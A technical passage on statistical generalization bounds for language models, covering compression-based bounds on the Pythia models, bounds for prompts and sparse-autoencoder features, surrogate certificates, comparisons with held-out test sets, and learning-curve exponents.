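For N weights of b bits, C is (N/D) × b ln 2. Finzi and colleagues study *compute-optimal* training, which divides a computing budget between model size and data so as to minimise the loss. This takes about 20 tokens per weight. With 3 bits per weight C is 0.104, which they round to 1/9. They then give typical values for each part of the bound:

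| Source | Formula | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of a random guess | C ln V | 1.22 |
| Variation of the losses | Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Rounding the weights to 3 bits | measured | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the risk is about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess.

The square-root form gives a much larger margin for the same model. Since Δ is at least about ln V, that margin is at least

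> 10.8 × √(1/18) = 2.5 nats,

compared with 1.2 for C ln V. With the best choice of α and the same 0.10 for rounding, the total comes to about 3.2 nats instead of 1.8. So the improvement comes from replacing √(C/2) with C, a factor of 2.1 when C = 1/9. The factor would be larger for a more compressible model, but it disappears at C = 1/2. Without any compression, 16-bit weights at 20 tokens per weight give C = 0.55, and the variance-based bound would have no advantage.

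When C is very small, the bound shrinks like √C again. Σ√C is then essentially the first term of Bernstein's inequality, and the variance of the losses does not tend to zero as models improve, because natural text is partly unpredictable. In the fits by Finzi and colleagues, Σ never falls below 0.27. With that value, Σ√C exceeds C ln V once C is below about 1/1,600.

### The Pythia models

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and publicly known training data. From each training run, they chose the point at which the model had seen about 20 tokens per weight, interpolating for the two smallest models. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and allowed a 1% probability that the bound fails. They left out the 12-billion-weight model because the rounding failed.

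For the others, the bound falls as the models grow. By their fit, Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.3 at 7 billion. (The table's 0.03 is computed with a Σ of 0.1, below this range. With 0.3, the total would be 1.9.) The loss from rounding also falls with size. But the two largest terms depend only on C and V, so at 4 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, they add up to 1.50 + 0.53 = 2.0 nats for a model of any size.

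Part of this is avoidable. The smoothing term √(2C) is a convenient upper limit on the cost of the best α, which is C/(1+C). For C = 1/9 the best α is 0.1, and the exact cost is

> (1+C) ln(1+C) − C ln C = 0.36 nats,

instead of 0.47. For small C the exact cost is of order C ln(1/C), far below √(2C).

For the bound to improve substantially with scale, C has to shrink. Finzi and colleagues argue that it does if we measure the information in a model differently. Suppose two computers start with the same untrained model. The first sends the training text to the second one token at a time, in a code based on the model's current probabilities, and both update their models after each token. The length of the message is the sum of the losses during training, and the second computer ends up with the text and the trained model. Subtracting the length of the same text coded with the final model's probabilities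 gives an estimate of the information in the model.

For the Pythia models, this estimate grows roughly like √N, so the information per token falls as models and data grow together. At these sizes, the estimate is still larger than the plain count of 4 bits per weight. The two curves would cross at about 20 to 30 billion weights, outside the range of the experiment. The estimate is not a strict upper limit, because a shorter code for the text may exist.

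### Prompts, sparse features and surrogates

The same kind of bound can apply to a prompt instead of a network's weights. Madras and colleagues searched for a short instruction that makes Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech. They weighted each candidate prompt by the probability that a language model gives to its text, so natural phrases have short descriptions. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 163%.

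*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and attaches a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates the model's internal state with a few features from a fixed dictionary. The class consists of versions of the model that may use only P of the dictionary's m features. Applying the square-root form to 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens gives a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for a random guess, and 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for a random guess.

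For GPT-2, the complexity term contributes 7.0 of the bound's 14.84 bits, mostly because it uses a loose estimate. The bound allows for every choice of P = 24,399 features out of m = 24,576, and it estimates the logarithm of the number of choices as P ln(em/P), or about 24,600. Choosing the features to keep is the same as choosing the 177 to drop, so the exact logarithm is only about 1,050. Using the exact value would reduce the complexity term to 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3.

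Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the unchanged model would give a tighter bound. With 70,000 sequences, the margin would be 0.08 bits, which would put GPT-2's risk below 8 bits. They prefer their own bound because it links the guarantee to the model's internal structure.

Bazinet and colleagues also certify an unmodified network, by way of a simpler *surrogate* that has a good bound of its own. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so for the 0-1 loss

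> risk of the network ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

If the surrogate's risk is at most 5% and it disagrees with the network on at most 2% of inputs, the network's risk is at most 7%. Estimating the disagreement requires new inputs but no labels, so the method is useful when labels are expensive. Bazinet and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and on language models that classify product reviews. They report much tighter bounds than those from earlier computable methods that leave the network unchanged.

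### Comparison with a held-out test set

The tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for image classifiers are within a few percentage points of the measured error. To obtain them, researchers typically train a network on part of the data and centre the prior on its weights. They then use the remaining records to adjust the posterior and compute the bound, which is valid because the prior does not depend on those records. However, they could instead have used the same records as a test set for the initial network.

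Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two uses of the data in fourteen published experiments. They computed the test-set bound with the relative-entropy form of Hoeffding's inequality, at the same confidence level of 96.5%. The test-set bound was tighter in thirteen of the fourteen. The table shows five of the experiments, including the exception.

| Data and network | Records in the bound | Test error | Test-set bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
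|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (emails) | 1,840 | 7.7% | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Electricity (prices) | 18,124 | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| MNIST (digits), convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.04% | 1.20% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), 15 layers | 30,000 | 16.9% | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, more data for the prior | 18,000 | 14.9% | 15.6% | 16.7% |

In these experiments the posterior stays close to the prior, so nearly all of the learning happens before the PAC-Bayes bound comes in.

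A low error is much harder to certify with a prior chosen without using any data. For Catoni's bound to certify an error of 1.5% from 60,000 digits, the prior must put at least 5 × 10⁻¹² of its weight on predictors that misclassify less than 1.65% of them. A predictor that guesses each digit at random has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of doing this well. Priors that favour compressible networks can meet the requirement, as Lotfi and others showed for image classifiers in 2022. Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute that success more to the idea of compression than to PAC-Bayes theory.

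Held-out data tightens the bound even more for language models. With 10 million held-out tokens and a cap of 13.1 nats, the Azuma–Hoeffding margin for the final model is 0.005 nats, compared with 1.8 from the model's description length. If training makes a single pass over the text, we can bound the average loss over training without held-out data. Each token is new when the model first predicts it, so the argument for the hospital that refits its threshold after every patient also applies. For 1.4 billion tokens, the number that corresponds to the smallest Pythia model, the margin is 0.0004 nats. This guarantee covers the average loss of all the successive models, including the poor early ones.

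### Exponents of learning curves

These comparisons establish how loose a bound is for one model at one sample size. They say nothing about the best possible power of n, since a bound with the right power can have a constant that is far too large for a given network. Learning curves, which plot the loss against the amount of data, seem to offer more direct evidence. For language models, the usual formula is

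> loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^β,

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove and the other constants come from a fit. Finzi and colleagues use a 2024 fit by Tamay Besiroglu and others, in which β = 0.37. Ten times as many tokens then divide the last term by 2.3. At a rate of 1/√D, they would divide it by 3.2.

An exponent below 1/2 doesn't violate the upper bounds, because those bounds concern ERM in a fixed class, and a single pass of training need not find the model with the smallest empirical risk. Even if it did, a conflict would appear only with far more data. For a fixed model size, the ratio of the fitted term to a bound of order 1/√D grows like D^0.13. If the fitted term is a tenth of the bound today, it will reach the bound only after the data has grown about 50 million times. In practice, developers also enlarge the model along with the data. If tokens per weight and bits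 per weight stay constant, so does C, and the square-root bound doesn't shrink.

A slow curve doesn't confirm the lower bounds either, because it follows one source of text instead of the worst distribution for each sample size. Over a few orders of magnitude, an exponent of 0.37 or 0.6 is compatible with ERM's universal rates for both finite and infinite VC dimension. A different training method might also have a steeper curve on the same text. The exponent also depends on the estimate of E, because subtracting a larger constant makes the remaining curve look steeper.

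A rate for language models therefore has to be proved from stated assumptions about text. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) assume that the probability of the next token is proportional to a product of two factors. The first reflects general patterns of language common to all documents, and the second depends on the context of the individual document. They then bound the risk of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in terms of the vocabulary size and the number and length of the documents.

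Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If each document could follow its own arbitrary rule for continuing the previous two tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 would allow 2.5 billion contexts, and no document is long enough to show what follows each one. Even with Kong and colleagues' assumption, the model is still far from real text. In real text, most tokens have almost no chance of coming next, but the model keeps the probabilities of different tokens too close together to allow this. Kong and colleagues present it as a starting point for theory.
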